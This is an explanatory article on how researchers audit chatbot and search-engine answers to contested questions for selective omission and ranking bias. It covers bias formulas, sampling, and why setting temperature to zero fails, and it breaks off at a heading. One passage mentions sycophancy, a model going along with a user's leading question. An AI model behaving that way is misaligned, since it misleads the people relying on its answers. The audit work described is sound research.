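# Auditing chatbot answers on contested questions for selective omission and ranking bias

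## What does it mean for a chatbot answer to be selective?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text. Search engines now use the same kind of model to write the summaries above their lists of links. Some of the questions people ask these systems are contested, meaning that informed people or political camps disagree about the facts, their weight or the values at stake. Examples include whether a city should cap rents and whether healthy middle-aged men should be screened for prostate cancer.

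A traditional search engine responds to a contested question with a list of pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes a new text. The reader gets one account of the dispute, in one order, based on the sources the system picked, and usually doesn't see what it left out. Researchers outside the companies have therefore begun to audit chatbots. An audit is a systematic outside test in which researchers send a system chosen inputs and record its outputs.

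### How a chatbot produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer is complete. If *c* stands for all the text in place before the answer begins, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, then the probability of the whole answer is

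P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁).

The program draws tokens at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so an early draw can affect the rest of the answer. An answer that happens to open with the benefits of a policy may reach its usual length before it gets to the costs.

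The probabilities come from training, first on a very large collection of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. The user's question is only one part of *c*. The company puts hidden instructions before it, which may set the tone and length of answers or how the model handles political topics. A product with memory adds notes from the user's earlier conversations, and one with web search runs a query and adds passages from the pages it fetches. Companies also arrange to use particular data. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT began in October 2026 to draw on US voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials. Answers in the same conversation can therefore rest on different sources, such as this material for a question about registering to vote and search results for one about tax policy.

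### Refusal, error, omission and ranking

An auditor may find four things in an answer to a contested question. A refusal openly declines the question, through an error, a stock message or the model's own words, so the user at least knows that something is missing. A factual error is a statement that is false or out of date. Selective omission is a pattern of leaving out relevant points while appearing to answer the question. Ranking bias is a systematic advantage in order or prominence for one side, person or source, as when one party's arguments regularly come first and get longer paragraphs.

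Slant, a broader term, is the degree to which an answer as a whole favours one side. Errors, omissions, ordering and word choice can all add to it.

An invented case shows how far an answer can lean without a false statement in it. Suppose a city has charged drivers for entering its centre for a year, and residents are about to vote on keeping the charge. Both camps accept the city's review of the first year. Traffic in the centre fell by 15%, and air pollution there fell by 10%. The charge raised $40 million, which the city spent on buses. Traffic on the ring road, which runs past the poorer districts, rose by 8%. Shops in the centre sold 4% less. The charge also takes a larger share of income from a low-paid driver than from a well-paid one. A resident asks a chatbot whether the charge has worked, and reads this:

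> Traffic in the city centre has fallen by 15% since the charge began, and the air there is cleaner. The charge has also raised $40 million, which the city has spent on buses. Some drivers remain unhappy about the cost.

Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the text contains all three findings in the charge's favour and none of the three against it. It mentions opposition last and presents it as a grumble from motorists, although the people living beside the ring road may not own a car. An equally accurate text could open with the ring road, go on to the shops and the low-paid drivers, and close by noting that supporters like the quieter centre. Two residents who each read a different version could go to the vote with opposite pictures of the same review, and neither would discover the problem by checking sentences one at a time.

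Restoring the three missing findings would fix the omission, but it might not fix the ranking if they all appeared in a subordinate clause at the end.

### Tests that count errors

Suppose a test of chatbots on how to cast a vote finds one answer in ten wrong or outdated. This error rate does not measure how often the chatbots left out something a voter needed. An answer that gives the right deadline for posting a ballot counts as correct, even if it fails to mention that the voter could also hand the ballot in.

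Counting incomplete answers as faulty can change an audit's results considerably. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six models on questions about voting in US states, chosen partly for recent rule changes and litigation. It judged 29% of the answers to its general English-language questions faulty. Of all the answers to those questions, 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. A count of errors alone would have missed the last group, which was the largest. ISD nonetheless judged that only the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate could seriously mislead voters. That weighting is reasonable for a question about a polling date, but it would be a poor one for the congestion charge, where the answer misleads entirely through what it omits.

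Chatbot answers can also become more accurate without becoming more complete. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, even as such systems were becoming more accurate. Some omissions of this kind are easy to count because anyone can compare a list of candidates with the official ballot.

Answers about politics are harder to test than answers about procedure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that the firm Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, so more than half failed without a factual error. How alarming that is depends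 on what the firm's graders counted as bias and good sourcing. Graders can check a factual error against a record, but to judge bias they need a standard of fairness that somebody has to choose and defend.

### Why one omission proves little

Every answer omits something. A 200-word reply about the congestion charge cannot cover the city's whole review, let alone the experience of other cities, and a reply that tried to would be useless to most people who asked. Teachers and newspaper editors leave things out for the same reason. So observing that an answer lacked some point is not enough to count as a finding.

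What counts as relevant also depends on the question. If the resident had asked only whether traffic in the centre had fallen, the shops' sales would have been irrelevant. Real questions often don't make clear what is relevant. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected about 11,000 health conversations from public logs of chatbot use. In 55% of them the user sent a single message. In others the user asked for a diagnosis or a treatment and only later disclosed relevant medical history, as patients do when they don't know which details matter. Paruchuri and colleagues also found leading questions, which can cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe. An auditor who finds a gap in an answer therefore has to consider how much of it resulted from the way the question was asked.

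A claim of selective omission therefore needs both a pattern and a comparison. If an auditor asks about the congestion charge 100 times, and 81 answers mention the money for buses but only 12 mention traffic diverted to the ring road, that pattern is a much better reason for suspicion than any single answer. But it could have an innocent explanation, perhaps that reports on road charges generally give more space to revenue than to diverted traffic. The auditor might then ask about a second city, where the other party introduced a similar charge with similar results. If 75 out of 100 answers mention the diverted traffic there, the difference matches the change of party, and the innocent explanation becomes less likely. If only 14 do, the chatbot seems to neglect diverted traffic wherever it occurs, which may still be a fault but isn't favouritism towards a party.

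A single omission can still be harmful. An answer about a medicine that leaves out a dangerous interaction is inadequate for the person who asked, regardless of what the chatbot says in 99 other conversations. The pattern across conversations matters for claiming that the system leans one way.

### Why an audit can rarely show intent

Even if the pattern is real and the comparison holds up, that doesn't show that someone at the company intended it. An outside auditor sees only what goes in and what comes out, and different causes can produce the same text. The training data may have contained more articles praising one party's charge than the other's. The people who rated answers during training may have preferred short, upbeat ones. The hidden instructions may require brevity, or the search tool may have ranked the city's press office first. Someone may also have written an instruction to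 play down the ring road. An auditor can rule out some of these causes, for instance by switching off web search and asking again, but such tests seldom show that a particular person intended the pattern.

One may object that this uncertainty does not excuse companies. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models handle political topics, argues that their political outputs are "not accidental nor unconnected from the decisions of their developers". It traces those decisions through every stage of design, from the selection of training data to the hidden instructions and the technical environment in which a model runs. It also notes that the companies state different aims. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it seeks political even-handedness. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias and pursues this mainly through objectivity. Press reports describe Google's Gemini as more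 reticent than its rivals about politicians and elections. Researchers who monitor models over time have found companies changing how they moderate politically sensitive topics without announcing it.

This is good evidence that companies' choices shape political answers, but weaker evidence that anyone chose a particular omission. A general instruction to be brief could remove the ring road from thousands of answers even if no employee had heard of the road. When answers on one topic change abruptly, somebody probably changed something, but finding out why would require internal documents, published instructions or the staff involved. Intent matters for blame and sometimes for law, though the resident reading about the charge is equally ill-informed whether or not the omission was deliberate.

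### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots political questions vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey from the same month by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots for information about politics, so as many as 44% may do so.

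Sampling error of a few points cannot explain a gap between 8% and 44%. The pollsters asked about different things. Pew asked about current use for one set of elections. AP-NORC asked about planned as well as past use, and about "AI", which is a broader term than "chatbot". Verasight asked about politics in general, and its respondents could count checking a claim they had seen online (24% did this) or reading up on a current issue (23%).

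Health shows the effect of wording more clearly, because Pew asked about it twice within months. In February 2026, 20% of US adults used chatbots "to get medical advice" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In June, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) put the share using them for health at 34%. The share of adults using chatbots for any purpose rose only from 49% to 51%, so most of the difference comes from how the question was asked. In June, Pew asked about eight reasons, such as working out the cause of symptoms, understanding lab results or getting health information quickly, and counted anyone who said yes to at least one. Someone who looks up a cholesterol reading may well not think of it as medical advice.

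The choice of denominator or frequency cut-off can double a figure. That 20% of all adults in February was 42% of chatbot users, and a headline may use either number. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 2% said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The share getting news from chatbots is 9% if only "often" and "sometimes" count, and 25% if "rarely" counts too.

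Two other surveys from late 2025 found lower shares of adults using AI for health information than an earlier one had. In Pew's October survey, 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes (Fierce Healthcare, *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*). The West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, conducted between October and December, found that about one in four used AI for health information (HealthDay, *One in four use AI for health information*, 2026). Paruchuri and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that found 31%. Only 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot by August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the 31% must reflect a different definition of use or a different sample, and the three figures don't show that health use fell.

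Logs of real conversations don't depend on people's memory or on how a survey question is worded, but they have other weaknesses. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9%, under a broad definition that included help with government forms. Most of those users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. The 3.9% is a share of conversations rather than people, so it doesn't contradict the survey figures. A person who asks about an election once a month among a hundred other requests counts fully in a survey but adds very little to the political share of a log. The conversations are also not a representative sample, because they come from people who agreed to release their chats, tried out models on a comparison site or made a conversation public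 themselves.

Survey questions about chatbots also miss people who read AI answers only in search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults in Pew's February survey read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than used chatbots for any purpose. Another 10% were not sure whether they had.

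## How were search engines audited for bias?

Researchers had been auditing search engines for about a decade before chatbots became popular, and most chatbot audits adapt those earlier methods. Much of the early work concerned personalization, in which a search engine changes its results based on recorded or inferred information about the user. The writer Eli Pariser had warned that personalization could enclose people in a "filter bubble" of agreeable information. In his best-known example, from the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got links to travel agencies. The example showed that results could differ, but not how often or why. Other audits tested whether the results everybody receives lean towards one side.

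### Scraping, sock puppets and volunteers

The simplest way to collect results is scraping, in which a program sends queries without logging in and saves the pages that come back. The researchers choose the queries, times and location, and no user's history affects the results. Scraping is also easy to do at scale. *Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 4 million scraped web addresses from the six months before the 2018 US midterm elections. But scraping captures only the results shown to someone who is not logged in and has no search history.

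Researchers can test what a search engine shows a particular kind of user by running an account or browser profile that imitates one, which auditors call a sock puppet. Because they control everything the account has done, they can change one feature and attribute any difference in the results to it. However, sock puppets are less realistic than real users, because a week of scripted clicks is a poor substitute for years of a person's searches.

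In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), Juneja and Mitra tested Amazon in two ways. They scraped the results of 48 vaccine queries for 15 days and found that 10.47% of the products promoted health misinformation and 8.99% debunked it. They then ran accounts that built up a history over seven days through actions such as clicking on products or adding them to a cart. Accounts that had acted on misleading products were recommended more of them than accounts that had acted on neutral or debunking ones. The scraped search results could not have revealed this, because the effect depended on an account's history.

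Volunteers supply real histories by installing a browser extension that runs the researchers' queries in their own browsers, under their own logins. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, recruited 99 people for a nine-day audit of YouTube, with 88 queries about the 2020 US presidential election. The extension collected results from each volunteer's ordinary browser window and from an incognito window, which withholds the user's stored data from websites. The search results hardly differed between the two windows, but the videos that YouTube lined up to play next differed a lot. Volunteers cost more to recruit than sock puppets cost to run. Researchers also can't assign volunteers' histories, so when two volunteers get different results, any of the many differences between them could be responsible.

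A browser extension can also record what people click on. Northeastern University describes one that ran during the 2018 and 2020 US election cycles and logged both the news sources Google showed users and those they then visited. Using these logs, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) found in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news…* that people chose to visit more partisan news than Google had shown them. Scraping and sock puppets could not have established this, because both rely on scripts rather than real users' choices.

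### Separating personalization from noise

Two people who send Google the same query can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. Google keeps updating its index of the web, its data centres may be slightly out of sync, and it tests changes on some searches. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues described an experiment that could distinguish this noise from personalization. They collected their data in the autumn of 2012, and many later audits copied their design.

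To test whether gender mattered, for example, researchers created three Google accounts that differed only in gender (female, male and "other"), plus a duplicate of the female account. All four sent the same query at the same moment, to the same Google server, from neighbouring internet addresses. The researchers ran 120 queries this way, most of them popular searches from 2011 and ten of them on health topics, and repeated the list every day for a week.

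The accounts also had to wait between queries, because one search can affect the next. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" from Boston and then immediately for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", Google added results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. They tried different delays with many pairs of queries and found that the effect faded after 10 minutes, so they set the wait at 11 minutes.

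The duplicate female account measured the remaining noise. It had the same features as the original and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results could only be noise. If the male account's results differed from the original female account's by no more than this noise floor, the experiment had found no personalization by gender.

Hannak and colleagues compared lists of results with two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of results that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for lists with the same contents in any order. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours that turns one list into the other. For example, if one account receives pages A, B, C, D and another receives B, A, C, E, the lists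 share three of five pages, so the Jaccard index is 0.6. Swapping A with B and replacing D with E makes the lists identical, so the edit distance is 2. If the second account had received B, A, C, D instead, the edit distance would have been 1 because of the change in order, but the Jaccard index would also have been 1, the same as for identical lists. An auditor needs both measures because the edit distance alone doesn't distinguish missing results from reordered ones.

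To measure how much Google personalized results for real people, the researchers paid 200 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to run 80 searches each while logged in to Google. Each time a worker sent a query, two scripts with fresh accounts sent the same one. The workers' results differed from the fresh accounts' results more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The top results varied least. Searches for companies and political topics, such as "home depot" and "human rights", were the most personalized, and factual health questions, such as "what is gout", were the least.

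The researchers used sock puppets to find out what caused the 11.7%. Age, gender, browser and operating system had no measurable effect. Neither did earlier searches, clicks on results or visits to other websites, although the researchers had given accounts the typical habits of different ages, incomes and ethnic groups. Only logging in and location made a difference. Logging in changed the order of results by about two places compared with a browser that stored no data, but it didn't change which results appeared. Location changed both, with an average Jaccard index of 0.91 and an average edit distance of 2.12 between states. Location probably also explains much of the difference in the workers' results, since Google showed them shops near their homes even though all their queries passed through a single internet address.

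This was weak support for the filter bubble, but didn't refute it. The 11.7% figure is a lower bound because the accounts had short histories and Google had switched off some kinds of personalization for the type of connection the workers used. Hannak and colleagues also stressed that their method could detect personalization but not prove its absence, because some feature they hadn't tested might trigger it.

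Tailoring results to location could still have sorted them by politics indirectly, since people in different places vote differently. In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues sent Google 240 queries that appeared to come from 59 places in the United States, using identical pairs to measure the noise. For local queries such as "airport", between 18% and 34% of results varied with location. For controversial ones, including "autism caused by vaccines" and "fluoridate water", the differences stayed very close to the noise floor. The noise floor was much higher for local queries than for controversial ones, so an auditor can't measure it on one topic and assume it holds for another.

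### Measuring which way a ranking leans

The Jaccard index and edit distance show that two lists differ, but not whether either favours a side. Detecting bias requires a score for each item. In *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues developed formulas for Twitter searches during the 2016 US presidential primaries. They gave each tweet a score *s* from −1 (Republican-leaning) to +1 (Democratic-leaning).

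Twitter's search worked in two stages. It gathered all the tweets that matched the query, and then a ranking system put them in order. The input bias of a query *q* is the mean score of all *n* matching items, before any ranking:

IB(*q*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

This is the lean that a user would meet on average if the site displayed matching tweets at random. To measure the lean of the ranked list, number the items from the top and take the mean score of the first *r*:

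B(*q*, *r*) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ᵣ) / *r*

The output bias is the average of these running means down to the last rank considered:

OB(*q*, *r*) = (B(*q*, 1) + B(*q*, 2) + … + B(*q*, *r*)) / *r*

The top item enters every running mean and the last item only one, so the formula gives more weight to what readers are more likely to see. Ranking bias is whatever the ordering has added:

RB(*q*, *r*) = OB(*q*, *r*) − IB(*q*)

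Take a query with only five matching items, which the system ranks in this order:

| Rank | Score | Running mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.000 |

The scores sum to 0, so the input bias is 0. The running means sum to 2.917, so the output bias is 2.917 / 5 = 0.583, and the ranking bias is also 0.583. Reversing the order of the five items changes both to −0.583. Neither list omits any items, so the difference comes entirely from the order.

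The size of the score depends on how steeply the weights fall with rank. In a list of five, this formula gives the top item 46% of the weight and the bottom item 4%. Weighting each item by 1 divided by its rank, as some other audits do, would give the same list a score of 0.46. Audits that use different weights can therefore find the same direction of bias but different amounts.

Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the formulas to 25 queries in the week of 14 to 21 December 2015. They saved the first page of results every ten minutes without logging in, and collected the 8.2 million matching tweets as the input. Searches for Bernie Sanders had an output bias of 0.71, but 0.55 of that was already in the input because most people tweeting about Sanders leaned Democratic. For the Republican Chris Christie, the ranking reversed the lean, from 0.27 in the input to −0.14 in the output. Two queries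 about the same event also differed by wording, with an output bias of 0.53 for "republican debate" and 0.31 for "rep debate".

A ranking rule that ignores politics could produce nearly all of the Christie result, without anyone having tuned the ranking to help Republicans. When the researchers ranked the same tweets purely by number of retweets, they got a ranking bias of −0.40 for Christie, almost the same as Twitter's −0.41.

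The scores are a weaker part of the method. Kulshrestha and colleagues scored each tweet by its author's political leaning, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed, rather than by its text. The author's leaning usually matched the content of strongly partisan tweets, but had little or no relation to the content of mildly partisan ones. An output bias of 0.29 for Donald Trump therefore means that Democratic-leaning people wrote many of the top tweets, but it doesn't show that many of those tweets mocked him, which can only be learned by reading them.

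The formulas also need an input that the auditor can observe. Twitter published its stream of tweets, but nobody outside Google can list all the pages that Google considered for a query. *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the work, therefore compared the two search engines' results directly. Google's were more favourable to the candidates, mainly because they included the candidates' own websites and social media profiles. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since someone who searches for a politician's name may well want the official site.

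### Google in volunteers' browsers

Hannak and colleagues had controlled almost everything, but their accounts had little history. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) recruited real users instead for *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*. In the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, 187 volunteers filled in a survey and installed a browser extension. The extension started with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump", "liberal" and "Russia", and added the four searches Google suggested for each, for a total of 105. It ran each query in an ordinary window and an incognito window at the same time, and collected 15,337 pairs of result pages.

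To compare the two pages in a pair, the researchers used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which counts differences near the top more heavily than differences further down. If *A*₁ is the share of results that two lists have in common at rank 1, *A*₂ the share among the top two, and so on, then

RBO = (1 − *p*) × (*A*₁ + *p* *A*₂ + *p*² *A*₃ + …)

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor picks. A low *p* concentrates the weight at the top. Identical lists have an RBO of 1, so Robertson and colleagues defined personalization as 1 − RBO. They set *p* at 0.938 so that the weights would match data on how often people click on each rank.

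Personalization was fairly low and did not differ by political party. It was 19.3% higher for volunteers who were logged in to Google than for those who were not, which is consistent with the findings of Hannak and colleagues. It was 37.6% higher on the day after the inauguration than four weeks later, so an audit on either date alone would have misrepresented the normal level.

Pairing the windows removed any effect of time, but also any effect of location, since both windows were on the same computer. The researchers had no second incognito window to measure how much results differed by chance, so some of the "personalization" must be noise. This matters less for comparisons between groups, provided the noise affected them equally. They also found more personalization among people with mildly positive or mildly negative opinions of Trump than among those with any other rating. That result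 is less reliable because each volunteer contributed many pairs of pages, and the statistical tests treated the pairs as independent.

In a companion paper, *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) used the same volunteers to study which way the results leaned. They scored each website by how readily registered voters of each party shared it on Twitter. They did not have access to Google's full set of candidate pages, so they compared the average lean of each results page with and without weights for rank. Google's ordering shifted the average to the right because results near the bottom leaned further left than those near the top. They found little evidence of filter bubbles.

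### Sock puppets searching TikTok about breast cancer

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) audited health searches on TikTok by varying the query while keeping the user constant. The study used 30 new sock puppet accounts, all posing as the same 45-year-old woman, and collected 9,020 search results from 15 to 21 May 2026. Some accounts used clinical queries, such as "core needle biopsy breast", and some looked for other patients' stories. The rest asked about alternative medicine or showed distrust of doctors, as in "avoid biopsy breast lump". Within each group, half the queries came from the point of view of a woman who had noticed a symptom, and half from one already in treatment.

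For women noticing symptoms, 54.1% of the relevant results of alternative-medicine queries contained possible misinformation, compared with 6.3% for clinical queries and 3.8% for patients' stories. The figures for women in treatment were almost the same. The low rate for patients' stories shows that everyday language alone doesn't attract misinformation. For alternative-medicine queries about symptoms, 63.8% of the top five results and 48.9% of those ranked 11th to 25th contained possible misinformation, so demoting a few videos would have changed little.

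The gap doesn't show that TikTok's ranking favours misinformation. Someone who searches for "natural ways to reduce breast lump" is asking for a kind of video that is often misleading, and the audit didn't measure which videos were available, so it couldn't separate the effect of TikTok's ranking from the effect of the videos it had to rank.

The 6.3% figure for clinical queries is also uncertain. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled the videos from screenshots, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones for only 50 videos. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 harmless videos, or about 10%. A similar error rate among the clinical results could account for all the misinformation reported there, but only a small part of the 54.1%.

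### Searches about Israel and Palestine

Most of the political audits so far concerned American elections. *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) audited Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo on a conflict that divides people across countries and languages. Between 30 March and 4 May 2024, it used sock puppets, which were automated browsers that appeared to be in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. The first group differed only in location. The second also had the browser set to the main local language. The third had the same language setting and had also visited 20 local news pages, either about the conflict or about subjects such as films and sport. The first two groups ran 27 queries about the conflict and 27 general ones, such as "how to tie a tie". The third ran a subset of ten.

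Results differed more between locations than within them, and the gap was wider for queries about the conflict. Adding the local language widened it further, especially on Google. Adding a browsing history increased the differences again, but the increase was statistically significant only for Google. Google says it doesn't use browsing history to personalize results for logged-out users. The significant increase also conflicts with the null result of Hannak and colleagues. Google may have changed in the 12 years between the two audits, or the effect may be specific to contested topics.

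Damião and colleagues concluded that search engines tailor results more than earlier research had reported. Part of that difference may come from their measure, 1 − RBO with *p* set at 0.7, which puts far more weight on the top ranks than the 0.938 used by Robertson and colleagues. If two lists differ only in the order of their first two results, the measured difference is 0.30 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.06 when it is 0.938. The contrast between conflict and general queries is also hard to interpret, since the conflict queries returned mostly news, which changes quickly and has many local versions. Queries about a big football tournament, which is also in the news, might have been a fairer comparison than queries about tying a tie.

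The researchers then had both GPT-4o and human workers label whether each news article leaned towards either side. GPT-4o called many more articles neutral. Among the rest, it found more that were pro-Palestinian, while the workers found more that were pro-Israeli. Yet by both sets of labels, pro-Palestinian articles were scarcer in the top three results than on the page as a whole, though this depended on the location. A labeller who sees every article as slightly too friendly to one side will misjudge the page's overall lean, but this error largely cancels when the top three results are compared with the rest. The finding about order is therefore more reliable than any statement about the overall lean.

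### What the methods assume

All these audits treat a page of results as a finite list of stable items. The Jaccard index requires a way to decide whether two items are the same, and a web address provides one. Edit distance and RBO require a definite order. The formulas of Kulshrestha and colleagues require a score for every item and, for ranking bias, a known set of items that the system chose from. The list also has to be stable over time. Hannak and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of about 0.9 between one day's results and the next, which is why a single duplicate account could give them a usable noise floor.

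Even before chatbots arrived, search pages no longer fully fit these assumptions. In the volunteers' data from 2017, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson found that direct-answer boxes and news cards made up nearly 65% of the items in first place. About two-thirds of the answer boxes had no web address that the researchers could extract, so a comparison of addresses would have missed them. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that the short extracts Google prints under each link generally amplified the partisanship of the pages they came from. An audit that scored only the websites would not detect this.

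The assumptions fail more completely for a chatbot, because the text is different each time and a paragraph has no numbered ranks. Even when a chatbot lists its sources, comparing the lists may not reveal much. Hannak and colleagues acknowledged that they measured only whether addresses differed, not whether the pages contained different information. Two answers about the congestion charge that cite the same five pages would have a Jaccard index of 1, even if only one of them mentioned the traffic on the ring road.

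## How many answers must be sampled when each one is different?

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot whether the congestion charge has worked, and the answer doesn't mention the ring road. If the auditor asks again, the chatbot may open with the ring road. Because the answer can change each time, the auditor has to describe the distribution of answers, meaning all the texts the chatbot might produce and how probable they are.

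An auditor can estimate particular features of the distribution of answers, even though there are far too many possible texts to list it in full. For selective omission, the most useful feature is the probability *p* that an answer mentions a given point. If *k* of *n* independent answers mention the point, the estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*.

If a point appears in each answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* answers in a row all omit it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A point with a *p* of 80% is missing from one answer in five, so a single omission is weak evidence that *p* is low. The same point is missing from five answers in a row only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), so five straight omissions are strong evidence that *p* is below 80%. But *p* could still be well above zero, because a point that appears in 30% of answers is missing from five in a row 17% of the time.

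### Identical questions about the war in Ukraine

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) reports an early audit that showed how much answers to the same question could vary. In October 2023, four people each put the same 28 questions related to Russian disinformation to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, which gave 336 answers in total. They started a new chat every time, used the same university network and worked at about the same time, so that differences between answers to the same question would mostly be due to chance.

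The researchers coded each answer as matching, partly matching or not matching what experts on the subject considered true. They then compared pairs of runs of the same chatbot and calculated the share of questions coded differently between the two runs, called the Hamming loss. It ranged from 3% for one pair of Perplexity runs to 53%, or about 15 of the 28 questions, for one pair of Bing Chat runs. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, Bard denied it in one run and treated it as a realistic possibility in another.

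The answers also varied in what they left out. Some answers that gave the Russian version of events added that it was false, and others didn't. For up to half of the questions, two runs of Bard differed in whether they included this warning. An auditor who ran Bard only once could have reported the warning as present or absent for many questions and then found the opposite on the next run.

Some of the variation may not have been chance. Four people typed the questions at four computers, and Makhortykh and colleagues could not rule out that the chatbots treated them differently. The coders also disagreed on some judgments of accuracy. Four runs are enough to show that answers vary, but we can learn little from them about any one question, because a point that appears in half of all answers has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all four runs or in none.

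*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a later audit in the same style that found much more consistency. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern. Repeated answers differed in whether they supported the false claim 3–4% of the time on average, except for Gemini's, which differed 17% of the time. The researchers suggest that better models may explain part of the drop in inconsistency from 2023, along with differences in the questions.

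Much of this consistency may also arise because only 5% of the answers in 2025 supported disinformation. Even if each answer had an independent 5% chance of doing so, two runs would differ on just 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of questions. A label that rarely applies will look consistent however random the chatbot is, so the 3–4% figure doesn't measure how much the rest of the text varied.

### Why a temperature of zero doesn't solve the problem

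An obvious response is to turn off the randomness. Many models have a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes how the program draws each token. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities stay the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%, and at zero the program picks the most probable token at every step.

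Setting the temperature to zero produces one text, but the auditor can't learn from it what users see. If the ring road appears in 45% of answers at the ordinary temperature, it may appear in none or all of them at zero, depending on a few close word choices. The auditor would then wrongly report that the chatbot always omits the ring road or that it never does.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this argument statistically under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" In its example, a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. Setting the temperature to zero turns every chance above 50% into 100% and every chance below 50% into 0%. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Asking each question more times could have reduced the randomness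 within questions, but it can't reduce the variance between them.

Answers still vary at a temperature of zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at that setting gave different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. The variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 can differ from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) in the last digit. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted in Willison (2025), considers the changing load on servers the main reason for the variation. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks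 higher (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026), and everything after that token may change. An auditor can't control this variation because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

Some companies no longer let users set the temperature on every model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message indicating that the model supported only the default value of 1. Auditors who want results that apply to ordinary use have to keep the default temperature and collect many answers.

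### Comparative sampling

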